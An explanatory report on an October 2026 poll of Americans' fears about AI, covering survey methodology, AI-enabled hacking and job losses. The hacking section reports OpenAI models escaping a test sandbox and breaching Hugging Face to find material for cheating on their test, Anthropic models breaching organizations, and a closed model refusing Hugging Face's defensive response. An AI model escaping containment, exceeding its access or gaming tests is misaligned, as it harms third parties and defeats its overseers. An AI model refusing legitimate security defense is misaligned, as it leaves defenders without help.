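# The AI harms Americans fear: the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026

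## The poll and its main findings

In October 2026, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked a national sample of American adults to rate the risk of five harms and the chances of four benefits from the growth of artificial intelligence (AI). Nearly three-quarters saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, about two-thirds of many jobs disappearing, and one in three of human extinction. Only 34% saw a "big chance" of AI making everyday tasks easier, the most widely expected benefit.

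ABC News published the main account of these results, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), on October 21, two weeks before the midterm elections. Technology leaders had recently warned about AI and called for steps to slow it down.

### How Ipsos ran the poll

Ipsos handled the sampling, fieldwork and data processing. It surveyed 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13 using an online questionnaire (Ipsos, 2026). The respondents all belong to KnowledgePanel, a standing panel of US adults that Ipsos recruits by random sampling.

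Ipsos recruits KnowledgePanel members at random, whereas anyone can join many other online panels. Volunteer panels consist of people who sought out surveys or the small rewards that often come with them, and nobody knows how likely any given American was to join. Because Ipsos invites people at random, even those with no interest in polls or AI can be selected, and statisticians can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the whole population. That calculation does not cover the effect of refusals, since people who join the panel and keep answering may differ from those who decline in ways that cannot be measured.

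Weighting corrects some of this. Suppose, for illustration, that adults under 30 make up a fifth of the population but only a sixth of those who answer. The pollster then counts each of their answers 1.2 times, and counts answers from over-represented groups as slightly less than one. Unequal weights also make the result less precise, because it depends more on fewer people's answers and chance can distort it more. Pollsters call this loss of precision a design effect, and Ipsos includes it in the margins of error it publishes.

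Ipsos put some questions to only a random half of the respondents, a common way to fit more questions into a survey without tiring people. For example, it asked which party people trust on 13 issues. Everyone answered about the economy and immigration. One half of the sample also answered about six other issues, including crime, inflation and Iran, while the other half answered about five, including health care, taxes and AI. Each half, of 1,271 to 1,274 people, is a random sample of the country, so its answers still represent all adults, but less precisely than the full sample's.

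ABC News does not say which of the AI questions, if any, were put to only half the respondents. All 2,545 respondents may have rated the five risks and four benefits, or only half of them may have, so the wider margin of error is safer to use. If Ipsos split the list of harms as it split the list of issues, the figures for hacking and for extinction could come from different people.

The AI questions were part of a long election survey. Ipsos lists the questions about voting plans, the House race and control of Congress first. Choosing between the parties may have affected people's later answers, but one poll cannot show how much.

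The poll also cannot show whether worry about AI is growing, because ABC News gives no earlier readings for the five risks or the four benefits. Comparing it with older polls in the series would be difficult anyway, because the series used telephone interviews before it moved online, and people sometimes answer an interviewer differently from an online questionnaire. The recent polls use much more similar methods. The April 2026 poll surveyed 2,560 adults from the same panel, with half-samples of 1,268 to 1,292 and the same margins of error as in October (Ipsos, 2026).

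### The margin of error

A margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for the chance of having drawn this sample and not another. Pollsters usually set it at 95% confidence: if they drew a great many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure for the population. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a proportion *p* give a certain answer, the margin is

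1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when opinion splits evenly, and pollsters quote the margin for that worst case. With *p* at one half, the formula simplifies to 0.98 / √*n*. For the full sample of 2,545, it gives about 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. Ipsos publishes 2 points, which allows for weighting and rounding. For a half-sample of 1,271, it gives 2.7 points, against a published 2.8. Halving the sample multiplies the margin by the square root of two, about 1.4.

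The 33% of respondents who see a high risk of extinction represent between 31% and 35% of American adults if everyone in the sample answered the question, and between about 30% and 36% if half did. In either case, that figure is too close to the 34% who see a big chance of easier everyday tasks to tell which group is larger.

Smaller groups have wider margins of error. In its crosstabs, which break answers down by group, Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos (2026) reports full-sample margins of 5 points for adults aged 18 to 29 and 3.7 for those 65 or older. The margins are 3.6 points each for Democrats and Republicans and 3.2 for independents, who here include everyone identifying with neither party. For half-sample questions, the margins are larger by the same factor of 1.4, or about 7 points for the youngest group.

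A gap between two groups carries the uncertainty of both, so its margin of error is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For Democrats and Republicans, that is about 5 points in the full sample and about 7 in a half-sample. The two parties are 16 points apart on extinction (40% and 24%), well beyond either margin. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. For example, 68% of Democrats and 63% of independents saw a high risk of losing the ability to make decisions. That 5-point gap barely exceeds the 4.8-point margin for a full-sample question, and it would be within the 6.8-point margin if only half the respondents were asked.

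These calculations cover only sampling error. Ipsos notes in the topline that polls also differ for other reasons, and the wording of a question can shift an answer by more than two points.

### What people answered

The poll's broadest AI question was whether AI is good or bad for society, and respondents said bad by 57% to 42%. ABC News reports that 17% called AI "extremely" bad for society and 2% called it "extremely" good. The remaining respondents split evenly, at 40% each, so the 15-point lead for "bad" comes entirely from the gap between the two "extremely" groups.

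People were more positive about AI's effect on their own lives than on society, with 50% calling it good for them personally and 42% calling it good for society. ABC News reports that Americans were more likely to call AI good than bad for themselves, but 49% said bad, and a one-point difference is well inside the margin of error, so the result is effectively a tie. As on the society question, more people chose the negative extreme, with 15% saying AI was extremely bad for them and 3% extremely good. The poll also covered regulation, President Trump's handling of AI, and data centers, the large computing facilities that AI runs on. Building new data centers in the country was opposed by 66%, and building one in their own community by 72%.

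The table shows the risk and benefit results that ABC News reports, along with respondents' views on AI's effect on society. All numbers are percentages. A dash means the article gives no figure for that group, and "majority" means it reports a majority without a number.

| Outcome | Answer counted | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Age and other breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
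| AI's effect on society | Bad | 57 | 63 | 58 | 47 | Under 30: 65; 30 to 39: 59; 40 and over: 53 |
| AI hacking secure computer systems | High risk | 73 | majority | majority | majority | Majorities in all age groups |
| Elimination of many jobs | High risk | 65 | majority | majority | majority | Majorities in all age and income groups |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | High risk | 62 | 68 | 63 | 55 | Under 50: 67 |
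| Increasing economic inequality | High risk | 54 | 66 | 57 | 36 | Similar majorities at all income levels |
| Human extinction | High risk | 33 | 40 | 34 | 24 | – |
| Making everyday tasks easier | Big chance | 34 | 29 | 33 | 42 | – |
| US dominance in AI technology | Big chance | 30 | 25 | 27 | 41 | – |
| Making people more productive | Big chance | 20 | – | – | – | Small minorities across demographic groups |
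| Making people more productive | Little or no chance | 38 | – | – | – | – |
| Creating many new jobs | Big chance | 13 | 9 | – | 17 | – |
| Creating many new jobs | Little or no chance | 52 | 60 | 54 | 42 | – |

For four of the five harms, more than half of adults saw a "high risk." At most slightly more than a third saw a "big chance" of any one benefit. Where the article gives figures for both parties, Democrats rate the risks higher and the benefits lower than Republicans do. The widest of these gaps, 30 points, is on economic inequality. Answers to that question differ little by income.

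### What "high risk" and "big chance" mean

Both labels are less exact than the percentages attached to them. "High risk" can mean that a harm is likely, that it would be severe, or some mixture of the two. Risk analysts usually combine likelihood and severity, often by multiplying them, but survey respondents have no instruction to do so.

Two people who both believe that AI has a 2% chance of wiping out humanity may still disagree about whether the risk is high. One may call it high because everyone would die, while the other may not because it will almost certainly not happen. Conversely, someone may feel sure that AI will eliminate many jobs but expect most of the people who held them to find new work within months. Whether that person reports a high risk depends on whether they judge risk by likelihood or severity.

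The 33% therefore doesn't measure how many Americans expect extinction, or how probable the public thinks it is on average. The order of the five harms, from hacking down to extinction, may differ from how people would rank them by likelihood. People can also rate something a "high risk" without personally fearing it. ABC News mentions no time frame in its account of the questions, so one respondent may have been thinking of next year and another of the next century.

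"Big chance" is narrower than "high risk" because it concerns only likelihood, not how much good an outcome would do or whether it would do any. US dominance in AI technology is listed among the benefits, but a respondent could think it very likely and dislike the idea. Because the two labels measure different things, the difference between their percentages has no clear meaning. ABC News points out that roughly the same share of people see a big chance of easier everyday tasks as see a high risk of extinction. This does not mean that Americans consider the two outcomes equally probable, and the same person could have given both answers.

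Respondents who did not see a big chance of a benefit did not necessarily rule it out. In the poll, 34% saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier. Many of the other 66% may think this fairly likely, or expect a small benefit. On whether AI would make people more productive, ABC News reports that 20% saw a big chance and 38% saw little or no chance. The other 42% gave some other answer or skipped the question.

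The article quotes the answer labels "high risk" and "little or no chance" but doesn't list all the choices, so the middle answers and the number of people who chose each are unknown. For easier tasks, US dominance and the harms, it reports only the top answer. The 67% who did not report a high risk of extinction may therefore include people who see a moderate risk as well as people who see none. New jobs are the only benefit about which the article shows a majority to be pessimistic, with 52% seeing little or no chance that AI will create many of them, 13% seeing a big chance, and 35% in neither group.

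## AI used to hack secure systems

ABC News reported that 73% of adults rated hacking a "high risk," including majorities in every party and age group. That was the highest share for any harm in the poll, eight points above job losses. The gap is too wide to be due to sampling error, even if different halves of the sample answered the two questions.

The phrase "AI hacking secure computer systems" can mean that someone uses AI to break into a bank or a hospital, or that an AI system breaks in somewhere without being told to. Both had happened by October 2026, and a respondent who followed the news could have had either in mind. The two cases need different remedies. Against criminals who use AI, organizations need better defenses and the police need to find the people responsible. When an AI system picks its own target, there may be no criminal to find, and the problem lies with the company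 that built or ran it.

A survey from the week before asked specifically about people misusing AI. According to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), 75% of Americans were concerned about bad actors using AI for things like cyberattacks, the most common worry it reports. That is close to the ABC poll's 73%, which may mean that most people in the ABC poll were also thinking of criminals and hostile governments. The similarity may equally be a coincidence, since people can be "concerned" about something without calling it a high risk.

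### How a break-in works

Most software contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider do things that the system should forbid. To break in, an attacker needs to know of a vulnerability and have an exploit, a working method of using it. The research group Epoch AI treats finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits as separate skills in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Finding a vulnerability might mean reading thousands of lines of code and noticing one that could corrupt the computer's memory. Developing the exploit means working out how to corrupt the memory so precisely that the program crashes or runs the attacker's own instructions.

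The attacker then has to reach a system that still has the flaw. Software makers publish fixes, called patches, but each organization has to install them, and many take weeks. Once inside, an intruder usually tries to move to other machines and find valuable data, then steals it or demands money. Some intruders don't need a software flaw because they can log in with a stolen password.

AI can make nearly every part of hacking cheaper. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that AI companies had improved their models' coding skills, which also made the models much better at analyzing large volumes of code for weaknesses. The models have also become better at operating other software, so they can carry out an attack as well as advise on one. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois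 added that AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, can work day and night for a fraction of what human attackers cost. Attackers can now try many targets instead of having to choose a few promising ones.

Writing exploits faster matters a great deal when repairs are slow. Suppose 10,000 organizations run the same program, and its maker publishes a patch for a serious vulnerability. Organizations have to check that the patch breaks nothing else, so every two weeks only half of those still unrepaired install it. After *t* days, 10,000 × 2^(−*t*/14) organizations are still open to attack, or 5,000 after two weeks and 2,500 after four. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the new version of the program with the old one to see roughly where the flaw was.

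If a skilled person needs four weeks to write the exploit, 2,500 organizations are still vulnerable when it is ready. If AI cuts the work to one day, about 9,500 are still vulnerable, nearly four times as many, even though organizations patch the same flaw just as quickly. To bring the number down to 2,500 within that day, they would have to install patches 28 times as fast, halving the number of unpatched organizations every 12 hours.

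An attacker may find a software flaw before the maker knows about it, when there is no patch to install. Most organizations with an open flaw never face an attempt to exploit it.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as able to surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic started a program, also called Project Glasswing, to use the model for defense first. It gave access to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

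In one example from the announcement, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the flawed line of code five million times without detecting the problem. It also combined several vulnerabilities in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers of all three had fixed these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

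Companies have an interest in making their products look powerful, and skeptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two skills. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Others had relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

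The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 well-known organizations. In April the count was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Project Glasswing had paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the practical gain was probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

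Epoch AI's index rests mostly on exercises, so it doesn't show how the model would do against an organization that is watching for intruders. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, in a field where models were already improving fast. The journalist Tom Quinn pointed out that the institute could not determine from those tests whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which matters because the poll item is about "secure" systems.

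In June, President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their public release, according to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. That month, Anthropic had to pull its Mythos models and a related model, Fable 5, over concerns that they would help hackers, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic later widened access again, and on October 6, three days before Ipsos began its interviews, it opened an expanded program that gives qualified professionals access to Mythos 5.1 and other models with fewer restrictions on security work.

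### Attacks before the poll

In the best-known case of 2025, one person used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack 17 organizations over roughly three months. The SmarterArticles blog post *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) recounts the case from a threat report that Anthropic published in August 2025. The attacker used the tool to collect passwords, enter networks and take Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records. Claude Code also helped write ransom demands based on what each victim could pay, some for more than half a million dollars. The attacker started with a stolen login and did not need years of hacking experience.

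In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), the security writer Daniel Miessler introduced a database of attacks since 2023 in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected in published reports. The database, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), listed 289 attacks by November 17, 2026. The right-hand columns of the table cover attacks that AI carried out partly or wholly on its own, not those in which it only helped a person.

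| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 | 45% |

These are counts of reports, as Miessler's site points out, so part of the rise may come from companies and journalists paying more attention. More attention doesn't explain the growing share in the last column as easily, though an attack that AI ran by itself is more newsworthy, and so more likely to be reported, than one in which it improved the wording of an email. Across the whole period, AI ran 25 of the 289 attacks on its own.

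The database also includes AI-assisted crimes that fall outside the poll item, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a romance scam with AI-made pictures of Brad Pitt. In both, the criminals deceived people and did not have to defeat a secure computer system. Miessler grades the evidence, rating 146 cases as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as merely suspected. Only 57 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers.

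Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced on July 16, 2026, that an AI agent had broken into its systems. No person had chosen the company as a target. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had done it (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test how well they could exploit vulnerable software, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. According to the company's account in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the models found a way onto the internet, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they could use to cheat on the test.

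Experts disagreed about how to describe the attack. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and that the models had followed instructions to use complex attack paths. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University called it the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a hacking operation by a language model. I don't think these views conflict very much. OpenAI is responsible because people there asked for hacking and removed some of the barriers to it, but the AI still broke in without direction because none of them asked for an attack on Hugging Face.

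Hugging Face said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to OODA Loop's summary, *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and data. Booth notes that the same behavior in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a second such disclosure by the end of July, in which Anthropic revealed that its models had breached three organizations.

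### Attacks that became public after the poll

Ipsos finished its interviews on October 13. Several of the most striking reports came out later, so they cannot have influenced the answers, but they help readers judge whether the answers were reasonable.

The first such case became public within a week of the poll. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had watched a Chinese-speaking hacker use AI agents to attack company websites. According to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), published on October 19, the agents broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins, while the hacker did almost none of the work. The campaign began on September 25 and was under way while people answered the poll, but the public did not yet know about it.

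Forlini reports that the agents tried more than 1,200 websites and used about $5,000 worth of AI services, or roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per successful break-in. More than nine in ten attempts failed, but the attacker would still profit if the average break-in brought in more than $50. It is unclear whether these did. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the hacker took, and breaking into a company's website often doesn't give access to its most sensitive systems.

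Forlini also describes a mid-October attack on OpenCode, an AI coding platform, in which the intruders entered the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money. Some lost as much as $1,700.

On November 16, Google's threat researchers said Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what they called the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). In under six hours, an AI system built and ran an operation that stole thousands of logins (IBTimes UK, *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*, 2026). Whether it was the first is disputable, because Hugging Face had already described the July intrusion as the work of an AI agent from beginning to end. Google also noted that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces.

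Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four of them succeeded, two against critical infrastructure. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes a warning from India's cybersecurity agency about AI-assisted attacks that abused companies' ordinary business procedures to trigger unauthorized payments. In December, Microsoft linked an AI tool to an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attackers reached subscriber records and planted malicious programs on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

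### What AI does for defenders

Software makers can use the same skills as attackers to find flaws, and they have some advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it, while outsiders often cannot see the code at all. When they fix a flaw, everyone who installs the new version benefits. If AI makes searching easy enough, software makers could in principle remove most serious flaws before anyone exploits them.

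The main evidence for this is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026), which reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large amount of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the newer model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. At a partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

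Finding flaws proved easier than fixing them. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the vulnerabilities it found there as serious. Human experts had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but agreed that only 1,094 were serious, so the model had overstated the danger in more than a third of the cases checked. Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%.

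In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic piece of public relations. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that Anthropic had not released enough detail for outsiders to check. He also found it strange that so few of the reported flaws had patches. Anthropic's explanation is that many of its reports were recent, that it may have missed unannounced patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

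The third explanation is the most worrying for defenders, and it is the situation in the invented example above. Anthropic says a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only bugs that already have a patch, so it probably understates the time needed, and users then have to install the patch. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Anthropic's customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. For now, the benefit seems to go mostly to organizations with the staff to act on what AI finds, while the open-source code that nearly everyone depends on gets repaired more slowly.

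Defenders also use AI to notice attacks and respond to them. Hugging Face credits AI-assisted detection with revealing the July intrusion (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). But safeguards hindered its response. Forlini reports that the company first turned to a closed model, one that users can reach only through its developer, and the model refused to help because the request looked like hacking. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Supporters of downloadable models take this as proof that defenders need them. The case supports their argument, but it doesn't refute the warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that such models could allow widespread and devastating attacks because anyone can customize them.

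Many Americans seem both to fear AI-assisted cyberattacks and to hope that AI will help detect them. In Navigator's survey, 67% found AI's ability to detect cyberattacks and security threats appealing, while 68% chose the most popular hope, finding information more easily. Since 75% were concerned about attacks, at least 42% held both views if Navigator asked the same people both questions. The ABC poll did not include better security among its four possible benefits, so its respondents could not express that hope.

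### How well the 73% fits the record

The 73% of Americans who rated the use of AI to hack secure systems a high risk were right, if "high risk" means likely. People were already using AI to break into computer systems before the poll, and AI systems had done so without direction at least once. The 27% who answered differently are harder to understand. Some who gave a lower rating may have been judging the damage rather than the likelihood. Others may have taken "secure" literally and doubted that AI could defeat good defenses.

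The damage recorded so far gives less reason for alarm. The published cases include theft of sensitive records, large ransom demands and intrusions at critical infrastructure, but none of the reports above describes a long blackout, a failed bank or deaths. They also don't show how much AI has added to ordinary crime. Anthropic's April announcement put the cost of all cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, and the few hundred cases in Miessler's database aren't enough to work out AI's share, if any. Respondents who judged risk by the harm done so far could reasonably have chosen a lower rating, but those who considered that costs were falling and AI was doing more of the work each year had good reason to choose "high".

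Doubt about whether AI can hack well-defended systems has weakened but not disappeared. Mythos Preview found flaws in software that experts had examined for decades, and OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to break into a technology company. But many of the successes involved stolen passwords or ordinary company websites, and an alert security team has a chance to catch noisy tools.

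Most Americans expected AI to make them less secure well before they could have read about Hugging Face, so the 73% should not be read as a reaction to the events of the summer. Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026) reports that 71% held that view in a survey of February 17 to 23, six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) describes an even earlier poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, in which nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, though only 43% thought it very likely. The questions differ too much to show a trend.

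## Job losses and economic inequality

In the poll, 65% of adults saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, including majorities in every age, party and income group. A smaller majority, 54%, saw a high risk that it would increase economic inequality, with similar majorities at every income level.

People can worry about job losses without worrying about inequality, and vice versa. A firm that replaces half its bookkeepers with software eliminates jobs and probably widens the gap between its owners and the people it dismissed. But software that helps weak bookkeepers catch up with strong ones narrows the gap between them, even if the firm then needs fewer bookkeepers. If the same respondents rated both harms, at least 11% of adults saw a high risk of many job losses but not of greater inequality.

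Few respondents seem to have expected AI to create as many jobs as it might eliminate, since only 13% saw a big chance of it creating many.

### Other polls on AI and jobs

In other 2026 polls, most people also expected job losses. CBS News and the polling company YouGov (2026) put the share at 65% in May, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a slightly higher figure from March. Fox News surveyed registered voters in April, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a question about the next ten years. The last three columns of the table are percentages, and a dash means the pollster's article gives no figure.

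| Poll | Respondents | Question | Fewer jobs, or hurts | More jobs, or helps | Little or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, May | 2,064 adults | Will AI increase, decrease or have no impact on the number of jobs available in the US? | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 1,397 adults | Are advances in AI likely to increase or decrease the number of job opportunities for people, or not make much difference? | 70 | 7 | 18 |
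| Fox News, April | 1,001 registered voters | Does AI help or hurt US job creation? | 56 | 21 | 21 |
| Gallup, 2026 | Adults | How will AI affect the number of US jobs over the next 10 years? | 79 | – | – |

The CBS and ABC figures match partly by coincidence. CBS asked whether the number of jobs would rise or fall, so its 65% includes people who expected even a small loss. ABC asked about the risk of losing many jobs, so its 65% can include people who found large losses alarming but unlikely.

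Quinnipiac and Gallup had asked their questions before, so their polls are better evidence of a change in opinion than the ABC poll. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and in Gallup's, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year. Quinnipiac's increase is far too large to be sampling error.

CBS also asked what AI companies were trying to achieve, and 78% said one aim was to replace human workers. Since only 65% expected fewer jobs, at least some people thought the companies would fail or new jobs would make up for the lost ones. In June, an Ipsos survey for the Groundwork Collaborative asked people to choose between two descriptions of AI at work. Of those surveyed, 67% thought it would make workers' experience worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure to be productive, and 30% thought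 it would free up time and help with harder tasks. The first option combined two complaints, so someone who worried only about pressure would also have chosen it.

### Jobs in general and one's own job

Workers are much less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In a Quinnipiac poll, 30% of employed people were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, while 48% were not concerned at all. Yet they were as pessimistic about the overall job market as other Americans, with 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expecting fewer opportunities. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher market than to imagine themselves losing out in it.

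Workers can consistently expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and be less concerned about their own. Suppose every worker believes that AI will eliminate one job in ten over the next decade, and that nobody can tell which. Each would then see a 90% chance of keeping their own job and could fairly say that they are not so concerned. The two answers would conflict only if workers' estimates of their own risk averaged less than the share of jobs they expected to disappear. Some workers probably are too confident, but Quinnipiac did not ask for probabilities, so the poll can't show how many.

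Employers can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who quit or retire. This hurts people looking for work, but Quinnipiac put its question about obsolete jobs only to people who were already employed. "Obsolete" is also a strong word, since an accountant might expect accounting to survive but still expect firms to employ fewer accountants.

More people worry when the question covers their whole household. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or another household member out of work, 37% did not, and 10% were unsure or gave no answer (Konduparty, 2026). If each earner in a two-earner household has an independent 10% chance of losing their job, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Parents may also worry more about a child starting a career than about themselves.

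The share of employed people who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about their jobs becoming obsolete rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026.

### How automating tasks affects the number of jobs

Economists often treat a job as a set of tasks. For example, a customer service representative answers routine questions, calms angry callers, records complaints and decides when to offer a refund. An occupation's exposure to AI is the share of its tasks that AI can do or speed up. Exposure shows where AI could change the work, but one occupation can gain jobs while another that is equally exposed loses them.

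The first step is for employers to use AI for some of the tasks, which they will do only if it is reliable enough and costs less than a person's time. AI may do a task alone, which economists call substitution, or help a person do it better or faster. Either way, each worker can produce more, so the employer needs fewer hours of work for the same output.

Whether the employer also needs fewer people depends largely on how customers respond to lower prices. Producing more per worker lowers the cost of each unit, and competition may force firms to cut their prices. Customers may then buy more, which creates work again. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

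Suppose an industry employs 1,000 people, each of whom produces 100 units a year, and AI raises output per worker by 25%, to 125 units. The industry can now make its original 100,000 units with 800 people, so with unchanged sales it needs 20% fewer workers. If wages stay the same and labor is the only cost, the cost of a unit also falls by 20%. Suppose firms pass on the whole saving. With a constant elasticity *ε*, sales grow by a factor of 1.25^*ε*, and the number of workers needed is

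1,000 × 1.25^(*ε* − 1).

| Elasticity of demand | Units sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (customers buy no more) | 100,000 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 112,000 | 894 |
| 1 | 125,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 140,000 | 1,118 |
| 2 | 156,000 | 1,250 |

The same technology removes 200 jobs in the first row of the table and adds 250 in the last. Payroll processing probably belongs near the top, because a company has no reason to pay its staff more often when each payment costs less to process. Custom software may belong nearer the bottom. Many small businesses want their own program but can't afford one, so a lower price could bring in first-time customers.

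The example's assumptions are favorable to AI in some ways. If labor makes up only half of an industry's costs, a 25% rise in output per worker lowers the price by 10%, and the price elasticity of demand must be about 2.1 to keep all 1,000 people employed. The AI also costs money, which reduces the saving. Firms with little competition may not lower their prices at all, in which case sales stay the same and 200 jobs are lost.

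New work can appear outside the industry. Customers who pay less for one product can spend the difference on others, and businesses need people to check AI's output or provide new services. But the 200 people who lost their jobs may not be able to do the new work, or may not live near it.

Optimists point out that people found new work after earlier waves of technology, and that real wages rose. Pessimists reply that AI may learn the new tasks as quickly as people do, in which case extra demand would create more work for AI and little for humans. The history of looms and tractors cannot settle this disagreement, because the people those machines replaced could move to work that the machines could not do.

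### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on AI's effect on employment so far comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied data from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to their less exposed peers, after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady.

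The three economists have since extended the records to June 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021, with between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees in any month. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rated how far a language model could take over each task in an occupation, and the economists use these ratings to measure the occupation's exposure. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure and compare the groups' employment growth since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

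Between 2022 and 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who held exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, compared with the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the less exposed ones. The economists' main figure is now this 19% shortfall.

By the study's current measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The published figures rose from 13% in the first version to 16% and then 19%, but they overstate the growth because the first two were calculated differently.

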